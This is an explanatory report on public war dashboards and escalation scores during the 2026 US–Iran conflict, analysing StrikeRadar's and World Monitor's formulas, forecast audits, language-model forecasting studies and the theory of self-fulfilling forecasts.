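# Feedback loops between automated crisis monitors, public alarm and official decisions

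## What crisis monitors are and what a feedback loop would require

A crisis monitor collects data about a possible war or other emergency and publishes a running assessment of it. Many monitors condense the assessment into a single number or level, the escalation score, which expresses how likely or how near the crisis is. Governments have produced such scores for decades but mostly kept them to themselves. In 2026 anyone with a browser could follow several at once during a war. Intelligence services had long worried that a widely watched score could change the crisis it measures, and this now became a public question.

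StrikeRadar is a free website that gives the chance of a US strike on Iran as a percentage and updates the figure every 30 minutes. Yonatan Back, an Israeli product manager with no coding background, launched it in January 2026, when protests had broken out across Iran and President Donald Trump was hinting at intervention. In *Israeli AI tool predicts likelihood of US strike on Iran in real time* (2026), Back told Ynet that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had designed the system, written the code and guided him through the launch in six hours. The site relies on open-source intelligence, which is analysis that uses only public data, in this case headlines, flight counts, oil prices and betting odds. By 29 January, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel's StrikeRadar seeks to predict when Trump will order strike on Iran*, hundreds of thousands of Israelis had come across it.

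On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at US bases in the region, and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which roughly a quarter of the world's seaborne crude oil passes. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) gives the main dates after that. The United States and Iran agreed a two-week ceasefire on 8 April and signed a memorandum of understanding on 18 June, which opened 60 days of talks. On 8 July American forces hit 80 Iranian targets, Iran struck back, and Trump declared the ceasefire over. The 60 days ended on 17 August with no final agreement. On 2 November Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end with no breakthrough* (2026) reported that messages were still passing through mediators. In early December, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), the talks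 had stalled and the two sides were still trading strikes, though less intensely than at the start of the war.

### Three kinds of monitor

A public dashboard is a website, open to anyone, that combines many data feeds on one screen. World Monitor, the largest of those that publish audience figures, began as a weekend project of Elie Habib, chief executive of the music-streaming company Anghami. It maps ships, aircraft, protests, market prices and news, and scores the instability of 31 countries. In *'God's view'* (Forster, 2026), a report for the news agency AFP, Habib said the site had drawn 4.4 million visits between January and mid-March. World Monitor now reports an audience of over 2 million people in more than 190 countries. The first figure counts visits and the second counts people, so they aren't directly comparable. A rival site, Monitor the Situation, had more than 3,200 simultaneous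 users at one point on a Friday in March.

Some dashboards describe the current situation without forecasting. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, rates the status of the war as "Worsening" on its page *Conflict With Iran*. Israel's Institute for National Security Studies publishes counts of launches, alerts, interceptions and casualties on its *Live Dashboard*. Strike Tracker lists individual attacks and labels each one confirmed, reported or chatter. Programs also retrieve data from dashboards. ClawHub's *StrikeRadar* add-on lets an AI assistant fetch Back's figure when its user asks how likely a strike is.

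A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price can be read as a probability, so a contract that pays one dollar and sells for ten cents implies a chance of about 10%. Polymarket is the best-known prediction market, and the published measure of its reach is the amount of money traded. By 25 February, an anonymous dashboard built around its odds, *US Strikes Iran By...?* (2026), showed $422 million of trading on the date of a US strike. That sum does not show how many people traded, and the odds also reach people who don't trade, because StrikeRadar uses them as an input and other dashboards display them live.

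The third kind of monitor is a warning system that a government runs for its own officials. The best-known case is the Soviet RYAN programme of the 1980s, in which intelligence officers gathered signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. States do not publish readership figures for such systems, which are designed for few readers. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes for the US military, illustrates how small and powerful such an audience can be. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar, satellite, drone and communications data into one picture from which commanders choose targets. Maven is a targeting tool, not a monitor of how near a war is, but its users can order an attack, unlike visitors to StrikeRadar.

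So the size of an audience is a poor guide to its influence. A classified estimate with twenty readers may reach every decision-maker, even if none of them looks at a dashboard with two million readers. Investors fall between the public and officials. They can move prices without holding office, and some buy country risk scores from firms such as GeoQuant.

### The dispute over war dashboards

The dashboards drew criticism as soon as the war made them popular. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Forster that they were "not truth engines". She was particularly worried that an AI model that has to judge how significant a report is, or what caused an event, would invent an answer. Craig Silverman, a journalist who covers digital deception, tested dashboards for usefulness to reporters and researchers. In *I analyzed 38 "situation monitoring" dashboards* (2026), he concluded that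 many offer only the illusion of being a trader or analyst with the relevant facts at hand.

Back's own revisions partly support the critics. StrikeRadar's *Methodology* lists three inputs that he removed because they proved unreliable in the February escalation. One counted American refuelling aircraft, which routinely switch off their transponders on operational missions, so the count missed the flights that mattered most. Another was the weather in Tehran. The third was the "Pentagon pizza" signal, named after the folk theory that a crisis brings a rush of orders to pizzerias near the Pentagon. Its source often returned randomised placeholder data, so part of the figure on the screen was sometimes random in the weeks before the war.

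The makers defend their monitors as a way to widen access. In *Israeli AI tool tracks likelihood of US strike on Iran*, Back told i24NEWS that his aim was "giving people access to strategic analysis" that governments and large organisations had kept for themselves. The same argument appears on Habib's site, where the contrast is with the "five-figure terminal" that professionals pay for. Other replies are more specific. World Monitor shows the source and time of what it displays, requires corroboration before it issues a breaking alert, and keeps a public record of how its forecasts turned out. On StrikeRadar's "About" page, Back writes that open methods encourage "critical thinking rather than panic".

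Both sides can be right, because openness can give more people access to a poor number. Openness has had one clear benefit, which is that outsiders know about the random pizza data because Back documented it. Neither a published formula nor an accurate score is enough to establish whether openness prevents panic. A wrong score can alarm people who believe it, just as a right one can.

### The four links of a loop

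A feedback loop, in this setting, is a chain in which a published score changes behaviour and the changed behaviour alters the event or the next score. Such a loop needs four links:

1. People or institutions see the score.
2. Some of them act on it.
3. Their action changes the event, or changes the data about the event.
4. The change returns to the score.

If any one of these fails, there is no loop, however dramatic the other three look.

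The audience figures show that people see the scores, but it also matters whether they know that others see them. A public signal is information that everyone sees and knows that everyone else sees. Suppose a website puts the chance of war at 80%. A shopper who thinks the figure is nonsense has no reason to stock up on fuel if she alone has read it, but she does if she knows that the whole town has read it, because her neighbours may buy the fuel first. Press coverage turns a score into a public signal, and so do the chatrooms that some dashboards run beside the map, where readers can see that others are reading too.

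Visit counts don't show what visitors did next. On StrikeRadar's front page, Back warns against using the score for personal, financial or safety decisions. World Monitor's paid tier, from $39.99 a month, comes closer to encouraging action. Subscribers can set alert rules by country and severity and receive alerts by email, Slack, Telegram or webhook, an automatic message from one program to another. A shipping firm that connected a webhook to its routing software would act on the monitor's alerts without a person reviewing them.

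Action can then make the forecast event more or less likely. A self-fulfilling forecast makes its own outcome more likely by being public. If a high score convinced Iranian commanders that bombers were hours away and they fired first, the score would have helped to cause the war it forecast. A self-defeating forecast makes its outcome less likely, as when the same score frightens mediators into urgent diplomacy that works. Self-defeating forecasts make a monitor's accuracy hard to judge, because a score of 80 followed by peace looks like a false alarm whether the danger was never real or the warning averted it.

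The other route is through the monitor's input data and does not involve generals or ministers. StrikeRadar's inputs include the price of Brent crude, the number of airliners over Iran, headlines from the BBC and Al Jazeera, and Polymarket's odds. Nervous traders can bid up oil, airlines can cancel flights, and editors can commission stories about public alarm. Each of these would raise the score even if American plans had not changed.

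Whether the change affects the score depends on the monitor's inputs. Public alarm could not have altered the Tehran weather that Back once included. Alarm can raise a count of missile launches only if it leads somebody to launch one. A trader's panic can affect StrikeRadar's score only because StrikeRadar tracks oil. The makers of a monitor therefore determine much of its exposure to its own effects when they choose its inputs.

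### Why timing proves none of the links

According to StrikeRadar's *Methodology*, nearly all of the site's signals were high at once in the days before the February strikes. A self-fulfilling forecast would produce this pattern, but so would a monitor that had no effect on events. Military preparations cause airlines to leave, oil traders to hedge and news coverage to become more alarming, all of which raise the score. The same preparations lead to the strike, so a high score can precede a war without helping to cause it.

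The same difficulty applies to each link in the loop. If the oil price rises an hour after StrikeRadar's reading does, traders may have been watching the site, or a single news report may have reached the headline counter before it reached the oil market.

Hindsight makes the problem worse, because there are many monitors and anyone looking back can pick the one that fits the story. On 25 February, Polymarket's odds of a US strike by the 28th were 10% and falling on hopes of a nuclear deal. Back also recalibrated StrikeRadar's levels after the strikes, so its account of the days before them is partly fitted to a known outcome.

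He told Israel Hayom that when he first set the scale, he anchored the top end to the run-up to Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 and to the night of 15 January 2026, when many people were convinced that an attack was imminent and none came. A high score therefore partly reflected resemblance to a night when people were very alarmed, so the score will rise and fall with public alarm even if nobody looks at it.

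A convincing test needs a change in the score that the danger did not cause. The faulty pizza feed accidentally supplied something like this. In one early version of StrikeRadar, the Pentagon signal carried 5% of the weight, so a random swing from 0 to 100 would have moved the total by about five points. With Back's logs, a researcher could compare oil prices and flight cancellations in the hours after random rises with those in the hours after random falls. If they differed, the score would be the likely reason, because random numbers contain no information about American plans. But five points is a small change, so even if the researcher found no effect, a jump from 40 to 90 might still have one.

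The labels also allow a comparison between scores of 60 and 61, which that early version displayed as "Elevated" and "High" respectively. The danger at the two scores is practically the same, so a clear difference in behaviour between them would be an effect of the label.

The cleanest design is an experiment in which a site shows its score to a random half of its visitors, hides it from the rest, and later asks both groups what they bought, sold or cancelled. This would test whether people act on the score, but not whether their actions move the oil price, because both groups would face the same price.

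## How an escalation score is computed

Yonatan Back publishes the arithmetic behind StrikeRadar, so anyone can work out by hand how far a jump in the oil price or a run of grim headlines would move its reading. Six signals, each scored from 0 to 100, go into a weighted sum:

Sum = 0.25 × news + 0.24 × aviation + 0.16 × oil + 0.15 × Trump headlines + 0.14 × Hormuz shipping + 0.06 × Polymarket

When two or more signals are high at once, a multiplier raises the sum, up to a ceiling of 100. The site then smooths the result and displays it as a percentage.

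### The six signals

StrikeRadar computes its news signal from the feeds of the BBC World Service and Al Jazeera English. It searches the headlines of articles about Iran for ten alarm words, including "strike", "missile" and "imminent". A headline with an alarm word counts as one alert, or as half an alert if it also mentions talks, a deal or a ceasefire. The program ignores stock phrases such as "war of words". It divides the number of alerts by the number of Iran articles, squares the result, multiplies it by 150 and limits the result to between 3 and 95.

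Suppose the feeds carry 20 articles on Iran, with eight full alerts and six half alerts. That counts as 11 alerts, which gives a ratio of 0.55 and a score of 45. Squaring the ratio keeps the score low for ordinary coverage, so a ratio of 0.2 scores only 6. It also makes the score rise faster at higher ratios. Going from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 8 points, while going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 16.

The Trump signal uses the same two feeds and the same curve. It takes headlines from the past week that name both Trump and Iran, and computes the share that sound escalatory ("ultimatum", "wipe out") rather than conciliatory ("talks", "peace"). It ignores headlines that contain both kinds of word. The Hormuz signal also uses the two feeds, and counts alarming articles about ships in or near the strait over seven days. It scores 5 for no articles, 25 for one, 45 for two, 65 for three, and 85 for four or more.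 Back calls these articles incidents, but the filter matches articles, so a seizure that both broadcasters cover could count twice. He warns that an article looking back at an old seizure can also create a phantom incident.

For aviation, the program counts the airliners over Iran in public data from the OpenSky Network, which collects aircraft transponder signals. About 100 or more is normal, and the score, which is adjusted for the time of day, rises as the count falls. The Polymarket signal is the price of a contract on a US or Israeli strike within seven days.

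The oil signal compares Brent crude with its average over the past seven days and ignores falls. A price that jumps and then stays high therefore stops adding to the score after about a week. On 3 July Brent stood at $101.13, 38.7% above its pre-war level, according to the St. Gallen Endowment's *Iran Conflict Scenario Monitor* (2026), but only the latest week's rise would have counted. The signal adds nothing at weekends, when the oil market is closed.

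### A worked example

The multiplier is 1.20 for two high signals, 1.35 for three and 1.50 for four or more. The final score falls into one of four levels: Quiet (0–30), Tense (31–60), Escalating (61–85) and War Window (86–100).

The table below uses invented signal values, leaves out smoothing and assumes that any signal of 50 or more counts as high. In the first reading, news, oil and Trump headlines are high. Then, as alarm spreads, traders bid up oil and bettors buy strike contracts, while headlines, flights and shipping reports do not change.

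| Signal | Weight | First reading | Points | After the alarm | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.25 | 60 | 15.0 | 60 | 15.0 |
| Aviation | 0.24 | 40 | 9.6 | 40 | 9.6 |
| Oil | 0.16 | 50 | 8.0 | 70 | 11.2 |
| Trump headlines | 0.15 | 60 | 9.0 | 60 | 9.0 |
| Hormuz shipping | 0.14 | 45 | 6.3 | 45 | 6.3 |
| Polymarket | 0.06 | 40 | 2.4 | 60 | 3.6 |
| Sum | | | 50.3 | | 54.7 |
| Multiplier | | | 1.35 | | 1.50 |
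| Score | | | 67.9 | | 82.1 |

The alarm adds 4.4 points to the sum and about 14 to the score. More than half of the increase comes from the multiplier, because Polymarket becomes the fourth high signal. Near the threshold, Polymarket affects the score more than its weight of 0.06 alone would. With oil already at 70, a rise in Polymarket from 49 to 50 would lift the score from 73 to 81.

Weekends have the opposite effect. If the first reading falls on a Friday and nothing changes except that the oil market closes, the sum drops to 42.3, only two signals are high, and the score settles at 50.8. The label changes from Escalating to Tense only because the market is closed for the weekend, as it was on the Saturday the war began.

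The result isn't a probability in the ordinary sense, although StrikeRadar displays it as a percentage and its front page is titled *USA Strike on Iran Probability Monitor*. If it were, strikes would follow about 82 of every 100 readings of 82%, but nothing in the formula ties the number to how often strikes have followed. With four signals high, a sum of 57.3 is enough for War Window, and a sum of 66.7 produces a reading of 100%, which doesn't mean a strike is certain. Back writes that StrikeRadar's goal is "not to predict the future", but visitors who see a percentage under the title "Probability Monitor" will probably still read it as a forecast.

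### Counting the same news several times

Three of the six sources come from the same two news feeds and together carry 54% of the weight, although Back describes the sources as independent and the signals as "orthogonal", meaning that each supplies information the others lack. For example, the invented headline "Trump threatens attack on Iran after tanker seized in Strait of Hormuz" would add a full alert to the news signal, an escalatory item to the Trump signal and an incident to the Hormuz signal.

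The overlap grew partly by accident. Back switched the Hormuz signal from live ship positions to headlines after the data provider locked the site's server out of its account. He argues that incidents predict more than ship counts do during a ceasefire anyway. That may be right, but the change also replaced a separate kind of data with a third signal drawn from the BBC and Al Jazeera.

Oil prices, flight counts and betting odds are separate data with a shared cause, because traders, airlines and bettors all follow the news. Back concedes in his notes that prediction markets often jump after a story breaks and that Trump's posture towards Iran moves markets.

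The multiplier treats agreement among signals as evidence in itself. Back reasons that a high news signal with everything else calm probably reflects rhetoric, while high news, empty skies, rising oil and rising odds together point to real danger. This would be sound if the signals varied independently, but a burst of rhetoric can raise the news and Trump signals together and trigger the multiplier without any change in the skies or the markets.

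How much several high signals should raise the estimated chance of a strike depends on whether the signals are independent. Suppose the chance of a strike in the coming week is 1%, and each signal is four times as likely to be high when a strike is coming as when it isn't. Four independent signals, all high, multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256, which raises the chance to 72%. If all four reflect the same news story, they multiply the odds by 4 only once, and the chance rises to about 4%. StrikeRadar's signals lie somewhere between these extremes, since airlines receive security advice that the public doesn't see. The multiplier is 1.50 whether the signals are independent or all reflect one story.

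This step would also strengthen a feedback loop. In the worked example, the formula counted the alarm of traders and bettors as corroboration.

### Smoothing and revisions

The first version of the gauge flickered whenever a data source misbehaved. Version 2.0 introduced smoothing. Every half hour the displayed value moves part of the way towards the latest reading, quickly when the reading is higher and slowly when it is lower. The gap closes by half in 3 hours on the way up and in 12 hours on the way down. In half-hour steps this works out as follows:

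- if the reading is higher, new value = old value + 0.109 × (reading − old value)
- if the reading is lower, new value = old value + 0.028 × (reading − old value)

Suppose an input flickers evenly between 0 and 100. Its average is 50, but the smoothed signal settles near 80 because each step up covers almost four times as much of the gap to the input as each step down. The steps balance when 0.109 × (100 − value) equals 0.028 × value. If the input spent only a fifth of its time at 100 and the rest at 0, the smoothed signal would be about 50. The smoothing therefore removes the flicker but turns noise into a high reading. If Back had kept the faulty Pentagon pizza feed and it had returned numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100, the smoothed signal would have hovered around 66.

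Back defends the asymmetry by arguing that missing an escalation is far worse than being slow to declare calm. He is surely right for a family in Tehran deciding whether to leave. The argument is weaker for a number that a crowd watches, because the display stays high after the cause has gone. If the reading fell overnight from 82 to 30, the gauge would still show 56 after 12 hours and 43 after a day.

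Rises may also appear later than Back states. He says the display shows about half of a real escalation within three hours, but he smooths each signal and then smooths the total. If he computes the total from the smoothed signals, the display shows only about 17% of a sudden rise after three hours and 63% after nine.

Version 2.0 also dropped the three unreliable signals: refuelling tankers, the pizza feed and the Tehran weather. Ynet had described tanker movements as a signal given extra weight because they fitted the American strikes of June 2025, but the tanker count failed at the next attack. Back removed the weather because it hardly changed, carried 1% of the weight and makes little difference to modern strike aircraft.

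The front page still describes an older formula with eight signals and a flat 15% multiplier. In that version, headlines had 16% of the weight. Internet traffic in Iran had another 16% because it was estimated to lead escalations by eight hours. The current formula doesn't include internet traffic, although Back doesn't list it among the signals he retired. A reading of 60 from January doesn't measure the same thing as a reading of 60 from the summer.

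### World Monitor's slower index

World Monitor's best-known score responds less to the day's headlines. Habib, in *Country Instability Index*, explains a 0–100 rating of how much stress a country is under now, which the site recalculates about every eight minutes:

Score = 0.40 × baseline risk + 0.60 × event score + boosts

The baseline reflects a country's long-run condition, so Yemen and Norway start from different values. The event score combines conflict (30%), unrest (25%), information (25%) and security (20%). The conflict and unrest scores use records of battles, riots and deaths from ACLED, an organisation that catalogues political violence. The information score uses headlines, and the security score uses military flights, ships, closed airspace and satellite-navigation jamming.

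Headlines therefore account for 15% of World Monitor's formula before boosts, compared with 54% of StrikeRadar's. If every headline signal rose by 20 points, World Monitor's score would rise by 3 and StrikeRadar's by 10.8 before any multiplier. World Monitor's slow baseline makes its index less responsive to current events, but also much less sensitive to a day of public alarm.

Boosts cover events outside the four families, such as earthquakes (up to 25 points), mass displacement (up to 20) and travel advisories (up to 15). Habib caps each boost so that no single feed can dominate the score. The caps add up to 119, so a country could still reach 100 on boosts alone.

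Floors limit how far the score can fall when press coverage fades. A country that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program classifies as in active war can't score below 70, and one under a "do not travel" advisory can't score below 60. For example, a country with a baseline of 50 and an event score of 45 would score 47, which Habib's scale calls Normal. A "do not travel" advisory would raise it to at least 60, Elevated, even if nothing had happened on the ground. Because advisories affect the index, if officials ever consulted the index before issuing one, the advisories and the index would reinforce each other.

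World Monitor's *CII Risk Scoring Methodology* describes its weights as "editorial" and based on an internal review of past incidents. StrikeRadar's weights seem to be the same kind, since Back doesn't derive them from outcomes either.

World Monitor's separate score for hotspots also counts some signals twice. It combines news activity (35%), the country's instability index (25%), geographic convergence (25%) and military activity (15%). The instability index already includes news and military activity, yet World Monitor presents the combined score as corroboration from independent data streams. According to World Monitor's *Geographic Convergence Score*, the convergence part adds 25 points for each kind of event in the same one-degree square of the map within a day. Protests, military flights and an earthquake in one square therefore earn the same 75 points as protests, military flights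 and warships. StrikeRadar's multiplier at least requires signals related to a strike.

### The audit of 32 forecasts

The instability index can't be right or wrong in the way a forecast can, because a stress level of 72 doesn't name an event. World Monitor also publishes forecasts that an AI system produces, and those can be checked. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

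Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A 70% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. In *We Grade Our Own Forecasts* (July 2026), Habib reported a Brier score of 0.202 over 32 forecasts and called it a modest improvement on ignorance.

Habib's table groups the forecasts by confidence and gives the share that came true in each group. These shares imply that only five of the 32 events happened. A forecaster who answered 0% to every question would have scored 5 ÷ 32, or 0.156, and beaten the system. The problem was in the middle of the range, where only four of the 22 forecasts between 40% and 70% came true.

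On three questions that a liquid betting market also covered, the market did better, scoring 0.010 to World Monitor's 0.040, though Habib rightly says that three questions prove nothing. He also reported that 92 of 124 resolved entries were void, mostly because their wording was too vague to judge. Cyber forecasts did best, at 0.111 over 11 cases, and infrastructure forecasts did worst, at 0.286.

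On 7 October Habib added a notice that the audit's figures were unreliable. The scoring program had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and graded some at a later probability than the one first published. The last error is serious for any monitor, because a forecast that moves towards the outcome as the deadline nears will always look better than the one people acted on. Habib deserves credit for publishing both the poor results and the withdrawal, but for now World Monitor has no usable record of accuracy.

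Even a clean Brier score would be hard to compare with another forecaster's, because some questions are easier than others. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters that the research group Epoch AI charts, therefore adjusts its scores for question difficulty.

### What counts as escalation

Both dashboards raise the score when violence appears in the news. Political scientists have spent decades studying whether that is the right thing to measure and how to turn events into numbers.

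One long-standing method gives every event a Goldstein score, positive for cooperation and negative for conflict, on a scale published in 1992. Recent work uses a language model to assign the scores. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) gives Google's Gemini the standard table of scores and allows it to make limited adjustments for severity and historical setting. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) covers 373,020 events between 1960 and 2024. Its entries for the United States and Russia in 2022 include American military aid to Ukraine at −8.0, a UN condemnation at −4.5 and a prisoner exchange at +7.0.

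Simply adding these scores would let one prisoner exchange cancel most of the military aid. Routine diplomacy also dominates the data. Cooperative events make up 83% of events, and the average score is +3.67, so a monitor built on such averages would need to compare each week with a normal week to detect a war.

The word "escalation" is also ambiguous. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) uses it for any change that makes a conflict more intense, including the outbreak of a war and an increase in fighting during one. StrikeRadar began as a gauge of whether an attack would come, but once the United States and Iran were trading strikes, the chance of "a strike" no longer distinguished a crisis from an ordinary day of fighting. Unlike the dashboards, the study trains its model on news text paired with the level of escalation that followed, so the outcomes determine the weights.

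In *What Is Escalation?*, Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024) distinguish how strongly an act indicates that a crisis is under way from whether the act tends to make the crisis last longer. A single weight combines the two. From written histories of 475 international crises, they recorded, sentence by sentence, who did what to whom. Expert coders did part of the work and a language model did the rest, which raised the number of observations from 9,358 to 15,487. The researchers kept a detail only if two experts, or one expert and the model, had reported it.

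They then trained a statistical model to predict how many steps of the story remained, based on how recently each of 140 kinds of behaviour had occurred, and tested it on crises left out of its training data. A behaviour counted as escalatory if it raised the predicted number of remaining steps. For the Cuban Missile Crisis, the model's first estimate was about ten more steps. The estimate fell with each withdrawal and attempt at mediation, and rose again when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

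Ultimatums, mobilisations, weapons tests and new military alliances pointed to a longer crisis across all the crises. Retreats and surrenders pointed to a shorter one, as did battles and attacks, to a lesser degree. Douglass and colleagues read this as support for the bargaining theory of war, in which fighting shows both sides who would win and so makes a settlement easier.

If the study is right, the word "attack" in a headline is a sign that a crisis is severe but gives little indication of whether it will get worse. There are good reasons for caution. The study is observational, so an attack may occur near the end of a crisis without causing the crisis to end. It measures time in sentences of a narrative, and historians may put mediation in the last paragraph out of habit. It also measures how long a crisis lasts, not how many people die in it. Still, the result is a problem for any formula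 in which every alarm word moves the score in the same direction.

The timing of indexes built from social media is also hard to interpret. *Cross-Platform Digital Discourse Analysis of Iran* (2026) builds an escalation index from how often military, nuclear, diplomatic and escalation-related words appear on Telegram and Reddit. It then shifts the index against a timeline of events to see which comes earlier. Online talk sometimes followed events and may sometimes have preceded them. The paper suggests early reporting or anticipation as explanations for a lead, but influence on events would produce the same lead. As with StrikeRadar, timing alone can't show which explanation is right.

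### Language models as judges

Keyword lists can't tell a threat from a report that a threat has receded, so some monitors use a language model. The WW3 Chance Index, which launched in March 2026, collects news every two hours, uses an AI model to classify each event, and gives the event an escalation weight. Physical military acts count 6.7 times as much as rhetoric, and each event's weight fades over 72 hours. This is a clear improvement on counting the word "war", but the site removes duplicates by web address, so reports of one air strike from five news agencies can count as five events.

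In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested how well five of the models judged the Iran war, which began after the models' training data ended. For each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, they gave the models only news published before then. The pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and the oldest were cut when the text became too long. The models answered 42 questions, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through Hormuz, each with a probability. The researchers checked the answers against events over at least a week.

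The measure was 1 minus the average gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster scores 1 and one who always says 50% scores 0.5. The models averaged 0.72, scoring highest on economic consequences (0.79) and lowest on political signalling and on whether the war would spread (0.67 each). Their lowest score on any date was 0.55, on 3 March, when all five gave high odds that more countries would be drawn in.

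The measure can favor overconfident judges, as Li and colleagues partly acknowledge. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A judge who says 70% will be off by 0.42 on average, while one who says 100% will be off by only 0.30. The Brier score, where lower is also better, reverses the order, giving 0.21 for the 70% answer and 0.30 for the 100% answer. Part of the 0.72 may therefore reward overconfidence, which is a flaw in a tool the public consults for signs of war. The researchers also picked the turning points afterwards, partly from what people in the region remembered most vividly. One question for 27 February, the day before the attack, included the information that an operation had been announced.

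The disagreement between models is more informative than the average. On 27 February all five were given the same articles, which reported both a huge American build-up and progress in talks in Geneva. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the day 0.81, on the reasoning that the build-up had made it hard for Trump to retreat and that diplomacy had low odds. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash treated the deployment as leverage, rated a negotiated outcome more likely, and gave scores of 0.63 and 0.65. Two monitors with the same feeds but different models could therefore have published quite different scores on the eve of the war, and a visitor would have had no way to tell which to trust.

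The models' forecasts did change sensibly. Before the strikes, the models predicted a quick diplomatic settlement. By 6 March, most predicted four to eight weeks of heavy fighting before an informal pause, and a durable peace only after months or years. The April ceasefire came a little under five weeks later, and by December there was still no peace agreement.

Using many judges doesn't remove the problem of shared evidence. The St. Gallen Endowment, a research body that normally tracks trade policy, ran 14 AI agents on the war for 126 days. One applied Thomas Schelling's theory of bargaining, another placed events on Herman Kahn's 44-rung ladder of escalation, and a "red team" argued against the consensus. According to the Endowment's *Analytical Perspectives*, every agent assessed the same evidence without seeing the others' answers, and readers should treat the resulting probabilities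 as a ranking.

The agents' last combined forecast, on 3 July, gave a 68% chance that the United States would stop its offensive strikes on Iran by the end of the month and a 94% chance that it would do so by 1 October. The ceasefire collapsed five days later, and the strikes were still going on in early December. Unless a lull between strikes counts as stopping, the fourteen agents agreed on a wrong forecast despite having different theories.

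## When a forecast changes what it forecasts

A Brier score is a fair test of a forecaster only if the forecast doesn't affect the event, as with a forecast of rain. Economists and sociologists have argued since the 1920s about forecasts that do affect the event. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023), his reason was that a forecast with authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the outcome. Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to ride to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can work that out too, so no prediction of where Holmes gets off stays right once both men know it.

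Morgenstern worried that publishing a forecast would make it wrong. The sociologist Robert Merton was more interested in forecasts that come true because they are published. In his parable in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), a sound bank fails because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. In another example, the representatives of two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable", so each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones. Stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about.

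Merton reserved the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for beliefs that start out false. This report uses it more broadly, since a score that raises a real 60% chance to 70% also helps to fulfil itself. Merton saw that such forecasts are hard to check afterwards, because the prophet can cite what happened as proof of having been right all along. In a footnote, he called the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that it fails. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists several later names for the idea, including the philosopher Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

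### How a published forecast can still be right

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls, answered Morgenstern. They accepted that a public forecast changes the outcome, but asked whether some forecast would still come true after people had reacted to it. Mathematicians call such a forecast a fixed point, because the published number and the resulting number are the same.

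The proof can be drawn in a square. The bottom edge represents the published score, from 0 to 100, and the side represents the percentage chance of a strike once people have seen that score. Along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the chance equals the score, so the forecast is right. A second line shows how the chance responds to the score. It starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, because a chance can't be below 0, and ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal, because a chance can't exceed 100. If this line is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and that is a fixed point.

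Mathematicians call the "without leaving the paper" condition continuity, meaning that a small change in the score makes only a small change in the chance. It fails if, for example, a mediator steps in whenever a monitor shows more than 50, and the chance of war is 20% with the mediator and 60% without. Every score up to 50 is then too low and every score above 50 is too high, so no score matches the chance of war that results from it. Labels make such jumps more likely, because an official may ignore a move from 84 to 85 but react when StrikeRadar's display changes to "War Window" at 86.

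Even where a fixed point exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response, including how far people will believe the forecast, which is a demanding requirement for a website. He also describes Rothschild's 1964 extension to farm prices, where growers decide what to plant from the price they expect. A perfect public forecast makes the price swings shrink until the price settles, but with an imperfect forecast it never settles. Jordan (1980) identified a further limit in *On the predictability of economic events*. In his model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

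Palacio-Vera's own model separates two types of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid the road they expect everyone else to take. With enough hermits, a forecaster who could be right in private can also be right in public, even without knowing how many people believe the forecast. If everyone is a tracker, a fully believed public forecast can come true even where no correct private forecast was possible, and the forecaster's main problem is being believed. A crisis monitor's ordinary readers belong to the more worrying group, because people who stock up on fuel when they expect their neighbours to do so are trackers.

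### Three forecasts that all come true

A proof that a correct forecast exists leaves open how many there are. Suppose that the chance of a strike depends on the published score s, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, like this:

Chance = 0.1 + 0.8 × s⁴ ÷ (s⁴ + 0.0625)

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such a curve for a real monitor, but its shape is plausible. If the monitor shows nothing alarming, the chance is 10%. Low scores barely change behaviour, scores around 50 change it a great deal, and higher scores have less additional effect because fewer people are left to alarm.

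| Published score | Chance of a strike after publication |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 19% |
| 45 | 42% |
| 50 | 50% |
| 55 | 58% |
| 70 | 73% |
| 79 | 79% |
| 100 | 85% |

Publishing a score of about 10, 50 or 79 produces a chance of a crisis that matches the score, but only 10 and 79 are stable. If a monitor sets each new score to the chance that its last score produced, a score that starts at 55 moves to 58, 61, 65 and 69, and settles at 79. A score that starts at 45 moves to 42, 36, 27, 16 and 11, and settles at 10. A score of 50 stays accurate only if nothing disturbs it, and a false headline that added five points would be enough to start the climb to 79.

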